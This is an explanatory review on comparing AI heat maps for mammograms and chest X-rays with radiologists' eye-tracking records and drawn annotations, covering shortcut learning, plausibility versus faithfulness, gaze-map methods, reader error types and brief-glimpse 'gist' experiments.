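# Should a model's attention match where human experts look?

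## Why models are checked against where experts look

AI models that read medical images usually return a number, such as a probability of cancer, without explaining it. To learn how the model reached that number, researchers compute an attribution map, a heat map that estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the output. They often compare this map with a record of where radiologists looked on the same image, or with an outline that a radiologist drew around the abnormality. The closer the match, the better they rate the model or the method that produced the map. The comparison matters in radiology because a doctor may have to act on the number.

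Consider a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that a model scores as highly suspicious. A radiologist has outlined a mass, a solid lump, near the top of the breast. The model's heat map is brightest several centimetres lower, over tissue where the radiologist sees nothing of note. Radiologist and model agree that the breast may contain a cancer, but apparently not on the evidence for it. Someone must now decide how far to trust the score: the radiologist, who has to choose whether to call the woman back for further tests, or the hospital, which has to choose whether to go on using the model. Had the map lit up the mass, people would commonly have taken it as evidence that the score rested on the cancer, as Jaheen (2026) notes in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*

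Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report two real cases of this kind in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*. Eight radiologists assessed 300 cases alone, then reassessed them more than two weeks later with the model's probability of cancer, suggested risk grades and heat map. In one case the model correctly called a lesion malignant. Seven of the eight readers thought the heat map highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign, missing the cancer. In the other case the model called a benign lesion malignant. Six readers thought the map was in the wrong place, and six kept their correct diagnosis of benign, avoiding a false alarm. It is hard to tell whether the map swayed anyone, because the readers saw it together with the model's other outputs and left most of their first assessments unchanged.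 Ignoring the model would have meant missing more cancers on average, since it caught 85% of them against 68% for the unaided readers, though it also raised more false alarms.

How often a map misses the lesion depends heavily on the kind of system. Jaheen tested research classifiers on 1,345 mammogram views that contained a cancer. With Grad-CAM, a common way of computing heat maps, the brightest point fell on the cancer or within 5 mm of it for 58% of lesions in non-dense breasts and 44% in dense ones, where white glandular tissue can hide a lump. Systems built for screening place marks on the mammogram as part of their output, and for cancers they score highly, these marks are much more accurate than the Grad-CAM maps. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, found that a commercial system marked the right place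 in at least one of the two standard views for all 126 screen-detected cancers in their sample, and in both views for 79%. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 such cancers with two other systems. Each system misplaced its mark in one case, which was the same for both.

Those samples contain only cancers that radiologists had found and that the systems had scored near the top of their range. The match is weaker for harder images. Among interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, Koch and colleagues found a correctly placed mark in 78%, again counting only top-scored examinations. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined mammograms taken four years before diagnosis that had already received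 high scores. The two systems' marks lay on the site of the later cancer in 61% and 57% of cases.

### Shortcuts

Researchers check maps of a model's attention because some models have scored well by using shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the condition. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that learned to recognise the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. Such a model would do well in testing but miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department without a drain.

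Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much a cue of this sort can raise a score. They pooled chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only 1% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, which means that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen one without it about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. A neural network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. Within each hospital system, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 and 0.733.

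To see whether networks would exploit the difference between hospitals, Zech and colleagues then built training sets that varied only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When both hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third system in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and dropped to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is far too wide for the small number of cases to explain.

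A heat map from the same study illustrates much of the appeal of checking maps. The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, which it did almost without error. Its map highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Because the map came from this separate network, it shows that the pneumonia model could have used the token, not that it did. Still, any radiologist who saw a pneumonia score with a map highlighting a metal token would distrust the score. Durak and colleagues state more generally that a model's focus on the wrong part of an image is a red flag, however accurate the model is.

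Some shortcuts, though, are not tied to one place in the image. Zech's network for identifying hospitals could recognize an NIH image with at least 95% certainty from most of its individual regions, on average 36 out of 49. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) reports an extreme case, found by testing public mammography datasets for cues with no diagnostic content. In one dataset, the width, height, pixel count and aspect ratio of the image file were enough to separate suspicious mammograms from normal ones with a mean AUC of 0.979. Resizing every image to the same dimensions removed that cue, but simple texture statistics, such as sharpness and contrast, still gave 0.847. If a model relied on overall sharpness, its attention map would have no particular object to highlight, such as a metal token.

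### What "attention" refers to

People who compare models with experts often use the word "attention" for both. The word covers four different things: where the eyes point, what the mind processes, what an expert later marks, and a set of numbers inside certain neural networks.

Eye trackers record where the eyes point. The eyes jump from spot to spot, and each pause on a spot, called a fixation, typically lasts a quarter to a third of a second. A gaze map combines the fixations of one or more people into a heat map, usually giving longer fixations more weight.

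Where people look can differ from what their minds process. A driver watching the car ahead can notice a cyclist at the edge of view, and a tired reader can stare at a line of print and take in nothing. Psychologists call what the driver does covert attention, and an eye tracker can't measure it directly. This matters in radiology because radiologists can sense that an image is abnormal from a glimpse too short for any search. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments that flash an image briefly and ask for a judgement, so it consists of answers rather than eye movements.

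Such experiments commonly report d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well an observer tells two kinds of image apart, with 0 for chance. It compares the rate of hits (abnormal images called abnormal) with the rate of false alarms (normal images called abnormal):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reader who calls 69% of the cancers abnormal and 31% of the normal mammograms abnormal has a d′ of about 1. One who calls both kinds abnormal equally often has a d′ of 0, however high the hit rate. If the evidence from each kind of image follows a bell curve of the same width, d′ and AUC convert into each other: a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, and Toufah and colleagues give 0.36 standard deviations as the equivalent of an AUC of 0.60.

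An annotated region is the outline, box or ellipse that an expert draws around a finding after deciding that it is there. It shows where the finding is, but not how the radiologist arrived at it or what else in the image made it look suspicious.

In a transformer, a type of neural network that cuts an image into patches, attention weights are numbers that set how much each patch draws on the others at a given stage of the computation. A large weight means that information passed from one patch to another at that stage, but it doesn't show how much the patch mattered to the final score, because many further steps follow.

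Writers also call attribution maps "attention", though these maps don't show attention weights either. Zhong and colleagues print maps built from attention weights, which link written descriptions of a lesion to parts of the ultrasound image. They also print attribution maps of the kind their readers saw, with captions that describe the red areas as a high level of "model attention". The shared name can mislead people into thinking that a red patch shows what the model looked at, much as a gaze map shows where a person looked. A convolutional network of the sort in Jaheen's study processes the whole mammogram every time, and its map is an estimate, made afterwards, of which parts affected the output.

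### Grading the map and grading the model

The comparison involves two properties of an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what a human would give or expect. For example, a heat map is plausible if it highlights the lump that a radiologist would have chosen. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model relied on. If a model relies on the chest drain, a heat map that highlights the drain is faithful but implausible. A map can also be plausible but unfaithful, highlighting a lump that had little to do with the score. Durak and colleagues regard this as arguably the more worrying failure, because nobody can distinguish such a map by eye from one that is both plausible and faithful.

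Setting a map beside an expert's gaze or outline measures plausibility. Researchers put the result to two different uses, and seldom say which.

One use of this check is to grade explanation methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues that compared three ways of computing heat maps for mammograms. The brightest point fell inside the radiologist's box 41% of the time with Grad-CAM, and 30% and 35% with two related methods. Concluding that Grad-CAM is the best of the three requires assuming that the model relied on the lesions.

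The other use is to grade the model's reasoning. Zhong and colleagues used the same map method on two versions of their ultrasound model, only one of which had learned from radiologists' written descriptions of each lesion. That version's maps were more compact and overlapped the lesions better. The other version's maps often highlighted irrelevant structures, even when its prediction was correct. The team concluded that the descriptions had made the model more interpretable, but this conclusion depends on the opposite assumption, that the maps are faithful.

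A poor match alone does not show which assumption has failed. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) stress that an explanation may look unreasonable because of a fault in the model or a fault in the method that produced the explanation, and that visual inspection cannot separate the two. The radiologist with the misplaced map therefore cannot tell by looking at it whether the model is bad or the map misrepresents a good model.

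Separating the two takes further tests on the model. Jaheen ran such tests and found that the classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts than in others. The poorer maps in dense breasts therefore partly reflected the classifiers' weaker reliance on the cancer. Tests of this kind are not yet standard. Of the 14 mammography studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed, five judged their explanations only by whether they looked right, and none tested whether the explanations helped radiologists. The reviewers also found that papers often claim a model is interpretable because its attention highlights the suspicious region, frequently without rigorously checking whether that attention shows what the model relies on.

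### The assumption behind the comparison

Whatever their purpose, people who score a heat map against an expert's gaze or drawing assume that the expert's evidence lies where the expert looks or draws. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a proposed framework for assessing the explanations that medical AI products offer, comes close to stating this assumption. It suggests that in mammography the most direct ground truth for a heat map might be the lesion as expert radiologists annotated it.

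For gaze, the assumption requires that the reader drew evidence from each spot they fixated on and little from anywhere else. For drawn regions, it requires that the outline contains what made the image suspicious and leaves out nothing important. Grading a model's reasoning also requires that a sound model would use the same evidence as the expert. Even if a radiologist is right about her own evidence, the model could have found other evidence that is just as real. Pesapane and colleagues caution that cues outside the lesion may genuinely contribute to a prediction, especially in models that estimate a woman's future risk of cancer.

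## What eye tracking and drawn regions record

### From eye positions to a gaze map

Most eye trackers shine invisible infrared light at the eye. A camera tracks the light's reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, along with the centre of the pupil. Software uses the relative positions of the two to calculate which point on the screen the eye is aimed at, as Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) explain in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*.

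The calculation has to be calibrated for each person. For *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recorded five specialist chest radiologists while they read chest X-rays and dictated reports. Each radiologist first looked at 13 targets at known places on the screen, and in the main phase repeated this at least every 25 X-rays. Researchers give distances on the screen in degrees of visual angle, because apparent size depends on distance. For someone sitting 60 to 70 cm from the screen, one degree covers a little over a centimetre. The average error in the main phase was 0.44°, or about half a centimetre, which is accurate enough to tell which part of a lung someone is looking at, but not which of two neighbouring specks.

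The REFLACX tracker measured the position of the eye 1,000 times a second. Software then sorted the measurements into fixations, when the eye pauses, and saccades, the fast jumps between them. It did this largely by speed, counting a movement faster than 35° a second as a saccade. Each fixation is stored as one average position with a start and end time, so 300 measurements from a 300-millisecond pause become a single point. This step loses little of value to radiology, but the result depends on settings such as the shortest pause that counts as a fixation. *What do experts look at and what do experts find* (Wolfe, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which tracked 17 readers on 80 mammograms, counted pauses as short as 50 milliseconds. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) reviewed 25 lung studies. Most of those that stated a minimum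 required 100 milliseconds, and one required 200.

A scanpath is the sequence of fixations and the saccades that join them, so it records how the search unfolded. On one mammogram in Wolfe's study, a reader's eyes reached a large mass at the second fixation, then left and returned twice, at the sixth and tenth. But scanpaths are hard to compare because they differ substantially each time someone views an image, as Wu and Wolfe (2019) point out in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. Researchers therefore often pool the fixations and ignore their order.

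A gaze map shows each fixation as a blurred spot, brighter the longer it lasted, and adds overlapping spots together. The reader who returned to the mass twice could therefore leave the same bright patch as someone who stared at it once. The map also loses the timing of each look, which can help link the look to a finding. The REFLACX radiologists were most likely to be looking at an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they finished naming it, but a map of the whole reading mixes those looks with all the others.

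The map records the total time spent looking at each spot, but not the reason for it. According to Brunyé and colleagues, a fixation can last longer because the spot is hard to make sense of, because it holds valuable information, or because the person is still planning where to look next. A bright patch may therefore mark a cancer, or a crossing of ribs and blood vessels that took a while to recognize as harmless.

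A flat map of fixations loses further information when the image is a CT scan, which is a stack of cross-sections that the reader scrolls through. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which 24 radiologists searched such stacks for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. Some kept their eyes on one part of the lung and scrolled quickly through the stack, while others looked widely across each slice before moving on. A single flat map would merge fixations from different slices, which show different tissue.

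People are poor at reporting where they looked, so their reports can't replace eye tracking. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment by Võ and colleagues in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places they thought they had fixated. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else might have looked.

### How far around a fixation people can see

Vision is sharp only near the point of fixation, but people pick up a good deal from the area around it. The useful field of view is the region in which someone can detect what they are looking for without moving their eyes. An eye tracker does not measure this region, so researchers have to estimate its size in separate experiments or assume one.

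Wu and Wolfe report two estimates of the visual field readers use to detect lung nodules on chest X-rays. Kundel and colleagues found that a field with a radius of 3.5°, or a circle about 7 cm across on a screen 60 cm away, was the most effective for detecting nodules during a search. Carmody and colleagues showed X-rays for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, and found that readers detected half as many nodules when the nodules were 5° from the point of fixation. The field has no sharp edge, as readers in Carmody's experiments detected some nodules as far as 15° away, according to Sheridan and Reingold (2017) in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*.

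Gaze maps largely omit this surrounding vision. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues recommend blurring each fixation using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°, to allow for measurement uncertainty. At 3.5° from the centre of the resulting spot, brightness falls to about 0.2% of its peak. Readers detect nodules well at that distance, but a nodule there is practically dark on the map unless another fixation falls nearer to it.

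The size of the field changes with the task, so a wider blur would not solve the problem. The field is larger for a big, high-contrast lesion than for a faint one, and smaller where the surrounding tissue is cluttered. Van De Luecht and Reed give 5° as the outer limit for chest X-rays and 2.7° for CT. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, a study of how interruptions affect the reading of CT scans, uses an estimate of 2.5° on the grounds that nobody knew how scrolling through depth changes the field. It also describes the conventional 5° for flat images as a diameter, whereas Van De Luecht and Reed call it a radius. Among the studies in their review, the distance within which a lesion counted as looked at ranged from 1° to 3°, a ninefold difference in the area of the circle.

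Any statement about how much of an image a reader examined depends on such a choice. The best-known figure comes from a CT study by Rubin and colleagues. Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists in the study searched an average of 26% of the lung tissue, and that this part contained 75% of the nodules. A random 26% of the lung would have contained about 26% of the nodules on average, so the readers looked mostly in the right places. They may have known where nodules tend to occur, or noticed many of them in their peripheral vision and then looked straight at them. They still missed some of the nodules in the part they searched. Van De Luecht and Reed's table of studies reports that the readers in Rubin's experiment detected between 12% and 55% of the nodules.

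Experts often look at less of an image than beginners do, and Wu and Wolfe treat this as a hallmark of growing skill. The evidence for this is clearer for flat images than for CT. In a systematic review, *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues (2016) found two chest X-ray studies in which more expert readers covered less of the image, and two chest CT studies in which readers who covered more performed better. Van De Luecht and Reed add that, in CT, experienced radiologists covered 17% more of the lung than inexperienced ones and correctly identified 12% more nodules. Wolfe and colleagues found few differences between six mammography specialists and seven trainees, though a real difference could easily go undetected in groups that small.

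Anyone who uses an expert's gaze map as a standard can't tell from the map why the expert didn't look directly at the dark areas. The expert may have skipped an area because disease is rare there, or may have judged it normal with peripheral vision while looking at a point a few centimetres away. In the second case, a model that relies on the area is using tissue that the expert also used.

We also can't assume that readers take in everything inside the useful field. Wolfe and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the term: the area in which a person could make out the target, the area to which they might shift attention without moving their eyes, and the area in which the next fixation is likely to fall. These areas overlap but can differ. When a reader's eyes were less than 2° from a mass, usually close enough for it to be visible, they moved to it within the next three saccades only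 about a third of the time.

### Lesions that readers look at and miss

Readers can look at a lesion and still miss it. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules, and sorted the missed nodules by what the eyes had done. According to Wu and Wolfe, about 30% were search errors, in which the reader never fixated the nodule. Another 25% were recognition errors, in which the reader looked at it only briefly. The remaining 45% were decision errors, in which the reader looked at the nodule for a long time, or repeatedly, and still did not report it.

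The split is similar for mammograms. In 1996, Krupinski found 25% search errors, 25% recognition errors and 50% decision errors, though her three experts missed only eight cancers between them. Wolfe and colleagues found the same percentages in a much larger set of misses, counting only cases in which the reader marked nothing. When they added cases in which the reader marked a wrong spot, search errors rose to 34% and decision errors fell to 39%. This is to be expected, because each trial ended with the reader's first mark, sometimes before the eyes had reached the cancer.

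The proportion of search errors depends on how close a reader's gaze must come to a lesion for it to count as fixated. Wolfe and colleagues required a fixation inside a box around the mass or within 1.5° of its centre. Brunyé and colleagues report that the original nodule work used 2.8°. A wider limit reclassifies some search errors as one of the other two kinds, even though the readers' eye movements are the same.

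The line between recognition and decision errors is even less reliable. Wolfe and colleagues give the original cut-off as 480 milliseconds, and Brunyé and colleagues give it as 600. Either way, a short look is taken to mean that the reader failed to recognise the lesion, and a long one that they recognised something and judged it wrongly. Carmody's group found that 300 milliseconds was enough for readers to detect 85% of nodules that they viewed directly. Someone who looks at a nodule for 400 milliseconds has thus had time to recognise it, yet a miss is counted as a recognition error. Wolfe and colleagues also added up all visits to a mass, so three glances of 200 milliseconds counted as a decision error even though each was short.

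The split also shifts with the task. Wu and Wolfe review studies of a related problem, in which readers who have found one abnormality miss a second. In one chest X-ray study, 35% of the errors were recognition errors, 58% were decision errors and very few were search errors, while in some kinds of abdominal X-ray examination most were search errors. So the exact percentages deserve little weight. The broader finding, that readers look at most of the lung nodules and breast masses they miss, has held up better.

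A gaze map can therefore be bright over a cancer that the radiologist called normal tissue, and the map does not distinguish this patch from one over a cancer that the radiologist reported. In this respect gaze can hold more information than the report. In 1990 Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed radiologists where their eyes had lingered and let them look again. Van De Luecht and Reed put the improvement from such second looks at 16%. Wu and Wolfe caution that eye-movement feedback has not helped in some other settings.

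The most famous example of looking without seeing is a CT experiment by Drew and colleagues, who inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of the last lung scan. The gorilla was about 48 times the size of an average nodule and easy to spot for anyone told to look for it, but 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report it. Those who missed it spent an average of nearly six seconds on the slices that contained it and 329 milliseconds looking at the gorilla itself. They were searching for small, white, round nodules, and the gorilla was large, dark and shaggy. As Wu and Wolfe acknowledge, gorillas do not occur in lungs, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often radiologists overlook real findings they were not searching for. It does show that experts can look directly at something conspicuous and not report it.

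Gaze nevertheless reaches many lesions quickly. In *Using Gaze-tracking Data and Mixture Distribution Analysis to Support a Holistic Model*, Kundel, Nodine and colleagues (2008) combined 400 recordings from three institutions of people reading mammograms with cancers. They measured how long each reader took to first fixate the cancer. The times fell into a fast group averaging 0.72 seconds and a slow group averaging 4.75 seconds. About 57% of the cancers belonged to the fast group, so readers very probably fixated them within the first second.

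Later papers sometimes give a higher figure. The introduction to *Finding cancer in mammograms*, for example, cites the 2008 study as showing that experts fixate 67% of breast cancers within a second. Kundel and colleagues reported a rate that high at only one of their three institutions, with six readers and nine cancers. The rate was 46% at another institution and averaged 60% over all 19 readers. Some sites also included readers still in training, so the figure does not describe experts alone.

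Readers reported 63% of the cancers they fixated early, within a second, and 52% of those they fixated late. They still failed to report more than a third of the cancers they fixated early. Kundel and colleagues concluded that the first detection happens before the eyes start to search. Experiments with very brief views test this claim more directly.

### What a drawn region marks

Annotated regions are made later in the process than fixations. In REFLACX, the radiologist first dictated a report while the tracker recorded their gaze, and could not go back to change the report. They then selected the abnormalities present from a list, and then drew an ellipse around each one. If they looked at a nodule for three seconds and then dismissed it, the nodule would therefore be bright in the gaze map but have no ellipse.

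Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues collected the ellipses to check whether gaze could locate abnormalities. They hoped that future projects could record gaze during ordinary work and skip the drawing. Drawing takes a lot of an expert's time, so drawn regions are scarce. One widely used collection of about 112,000 chest X-rays has hand-drawn boxes for only 880 of them. People who train or test detection software mostly need such regions to locate findings, so they do not ask radiologists to mark everything that contributed to a diagnosis.

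For example, a radiologist judges whether the heart is enlarged largely by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so the evidence includes the edges of the rib cage, but the ellipse goes around the heart. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. To tell fluid in the lungs from pneumonia, radiologists often consider whether the white areas are symmetrical, how large the heart is and whether the blood vessels look congested. They also compare a suspicious patch with the same place in the opposite lung. The healthy side is then part of the evidence, and the radiologist may well look at it, but it lies outside any region drawn around the disease.

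A drawn region also depends on what the person drawing it knew. The REFLACX radiologists had a single frontal X-ray, without the side view, earlier images or the patient's history, and no biopsy or scan confirmed their opinions. Other researchers establish the diagnosis independently of the readers. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, a study of mammogram reading, used cancers proved by biopsy and normal cases that had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Two radiologists had originally assessed each case, and one of them had got it wrong. If the researchers had relied on one reader's marks, they would have counted some proven cancers as normal tissue.

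A biopsy confirms a cancer, but someone still has to draw its border on the image, often with hindsight. Wolfe and colleagues describe cancers that radiologists can find on an older mammogram once they know where the disease later appeared. A region drawn on that older image may be accurate and still mark something that hardly any radiologist would have noticed at the time.

A single reader's marks are also likely to be incomplete because readers who have found one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss a second. This effect accounts for up to a third of errors in certain kinds of radiological reading, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021). A model that correctly responds to a second abnormality the reader missed would score worse against that reader's marks.

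### Disagreement between readers

Before the main phase of REFLACX, all five radiologists read the same X-rays, first a set of 59 and then a set of 50. Between the two sets, they discussed cases they had disagreed on, and the team clarified the list of abnormalities. The table gives results from the second set. The kappa column measures how well the radiologists agreed on whether a finding was present, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overlap column applies when two radiologists both reported a finding, and gives the area their ellipses share divided by the total area the two cover.

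| Finding in Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues | Agreement on presence (kappa) | Overlap of ellipses | X-rays used for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart outline | 0.55 | 0.75 | 20 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 17 |
| Ground-glass opacity (a hazy whitening) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 16 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 0.25 | 0.37 | 19 |
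| Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 11 |
| Pleural abnormality (fluid or thickening around the lung) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 18 |

The heart has a visible border, and two radiologists who both thought it was enlarged drew nearly the same ellipse. Most other findings fade gradually into normal lung, and the ellipses around them differed much more. An overlap of 0.37 between two ellipses of equal size means that each covers only a little over half of the other. The radiologists could draw consistently when a structure had an edge, and their boxes around the whole of the heart and lungs overlapped by 0.92.

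Radiologists can agree that a finding is present without agreeing on its extent. They agreed best on the presence of pleural abnormalities, yet these had the lowest overlap in the table. This is probably because fluid around the lung often forms a thin band along its edge, where a small shift between two narrow ellipses removes most of their common area. For pulmonary edema, agreement was poor on both presence and extent. Its kappa was 0.10, barely above chance, and the overlap was 0.36 even among the radiologists who reported it. All the kappas come from only 50 X-rays, and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues note that some of the low ones may reflect how rare a finding was in the set.

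A single region also makes little sense for edema, because the fluid may be spread through both lungs. Some radiologists may circle the whiter parts while others circle everything. A heat map that closely matched one radiologist's ellipse would then match another's badly, even though no one had made an error.

REFLACX also records how certain the radiologist was about each ellipse, on a scale from "unlikely" (below 10%) to "consistent with" (above 90%). An ellipse could have two labels if the same shadow might be evidence of either condition. Researchers lose this information when they turn the ellipses into a mask that marks each pixel only as inside or outside.

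### Gaze and ellipses from the same readers

The REFLACX radiologists had their gaze recorded and drew ellipses on the same images, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues could measure how closely the two match. They used 96 X-rays from the shared sets, each with gaze recordings and at least one ellipse. For each reading, they calculated the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the radiologist's gaze map and a mask of all the ellipses that radiologist had drawn. The average correlation was 0.380, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation.

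They then replaced each gaze map with an average of the gaze maps from all the X-rays, fitted to the position of the chest in the image. This average map shows where radiologists usually look on a chest X-ray and contains no information about the particular patient. It still reached 0.326, and the gaze on the individual X-ray added 0.054. Most of the match between gaze and ellipses therefore comes from radiologists spending most of their time on the lungs and heart, where they also draw most of their ellipses.

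These numbers understate how well gaze can locate a finding. A gaze map has peaks and an ellipse mask is flat, so even a reader who looked only at the abnormalities would score below 1. The recordings also cover the whole dictation, during which the radiologists had to examine normal structures. The 2.5-second lag between a look and a spoken finding suggests that a map built only from gaze shortly before each finding was mentioned would match the ellipses better. Still, the two records differ so much, even when they come from the same person and the same reading, that a model whose heat map matched one perfectly would score poorly against the other.

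The setting may have affected the radiologists' gaze too. They had to keep their heads within a small space, so they probably zoomed in more often than they would at work, where they can lean towards the screen. They also tired faster than usual and found the image quality worse than they were used to.

Lee and colleagues, who trained a model called GazeX on the REFLACX recordings, examined how closely the radiologists' gaze agreed on 41 chest X-rays that all five had read. They compared the radiologists' eye paths over the course of each reading, in pairs, and found an average correlation of 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position, which they describe as moderate agreement. These correlations are between eye paths, so they are not comparable with the 0.380 between gaze maps and ellipses.

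The same team also compared the radiologists with each other using a different kind of map. They took the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before each spoken finding, clustered them, discarded stray points and replaced each cluster with a smooth patch. The average similarity between radiologists on these maps was above 0.90, and the closest pair reached 0.94. The scores rose partly because the maps include only moments when a radiologist was about to name a finding, and partly because of the smoothing and the use of cosine similarity, which gives high values to any two maps with broad patches over the same area of the chest. The same five radiologists can appear to agree moderately or almost completely, depending on how much of the scanpath the researchers keep.

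## What radiologists can tell from a half-second view

Researchers test what radiologists know before they start to search by showing them an image for a fraction of a second and then asking whether it looked abnormal. Most of the evidence that radiologists can get an overall impression, or gist, of an image from a glimpse comes from these experiments, not from eye tracking.

### The brief-presentation experiment

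*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) used a procedure that later mammogram studies have largely kept. In each trial, the radiologist looks at a cross in the middle of the screen for half a second, then sees the mammograms for half a second. A white outline of the breasts then replaces the mammograms and acts as a mask, cutting short the visual processing that would otherwise continue for a moment after they disappear. The radiologist clicks on the outline where an abnormality is most likely to be, even if the mammograms looked normal, then rates the likelihood of an abnormality from 0 to 100.

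To calculate d′, the team counted every rating on the abnormal side of 50 as "abnormal". They scored the clicks separately, by counting how many landed in a region around the lesion. The chance level is the share of the breast that the region covers, because a random click would land there that often.

In half a second, a radiologist can make perhaps two deliberate fixations, too few to work through a mammogram. Without an eye tracker, researchers cannot tell where those fixations fell. A radiologist whose ratings beat chance must have used information in the images, but the ratings alone do not show which part it came from. Researchers can find out by changing what the images contain, for instance by leaving out the lesion.

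The task also differs quite a bit from ordinary screening. Radiologists in these studies see one or two shrunken images, with no earlier ones for comparison, and usually at least half of the images come from women who have cancer or will develop it. Evans and colleagues put the cancer rate among screened women at about 0.3%.

### Two accounts of the first glance

The method dates to 1975, when Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, less than a typical fixation. The radiologists judged about 70% of them correctly, according to *Finding cancer in mammograms*. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, give the result as a d′ of 1.0, compared with 2.5 with unlimited viewing time. For a reader who makes both kinds of error equally often, those values correspond to about 69% and 89% correct. The glimpse was surprisingly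 informative, but a radiologist who relied on it would make nearly three times as many errors as one with unlimited time.

Kundel and Nodine explained the result with a two-stage model. The radiologist first takes in the whole image and compares it with a mental picture of normal anatomy, then moves their eyes to anything that stands out as different to examine it more closely. In this model, the first glance is useful because it includes a location. The model fits well with the eye-tracking finding that readers often fixate a cancer within a second. Wu and Wolfe add that attention can move faster than the eyes, so a reader's attention may have reached the cancer before their eyes began to move.

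Evans, Wolfe and their colleagues proposed another kind of first impression. People who glimpse a photograph can often say that it contained an animal without knowing which animal or where it was. They seem to do this by using statistics of the whole image, such as the average size and orientation of its elements, before they identify any single object. Evans and Wolfe suggest that radiologists have learned similar statistics for mammograms. These would give them a global signal, meaning evidence of disease that is spread across the image and can't be marked in any one place. Such a signal could prompt a radiologist to search more thoroughly but couldn't show where to look.

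Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, use two everyday scenes to illustrate the difference between knowing where something is and knowing only whether it is likely to be there. You know roughly where to look for the toaster after a glimpse of a kitchen, whereas after a glimpse of a shelf of textbooks, you know that it probably holds no romance novels but not where any particular book is. Radiologists may well have both abilities, and *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* concludes that there are probably two types of gist.

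Experiments can still test whether the second type exists. If a glimpse only guided the eyes, radiologists who sensed an abnormality should be able to click near it, and a breast without a lesion should look normal to them. Evans and colleagues first reported evidence against the first prediction in 2013, using mammograms with subtle cancers. According to the summary in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists reached a d′ of about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and about 1 after two seconds, while people without medical training could not do the task. After half a second, the radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones, but their clicks hit the lesions no more often than chance.

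### Where in the image the signal lies

The 2016 study by Evans and colleagues used four experiments to investigate what the radiologists were detecting. Forty-nine breast specialists took part, with 9 to 15 in each experiment. The cancers were subtle masses and architectural distortions, in which the tissue looks pulled out of shape, often without a distinct lump. The team excluded calcifications because they appear as bright white spots, which radiologists could be expected to notice in half a second.

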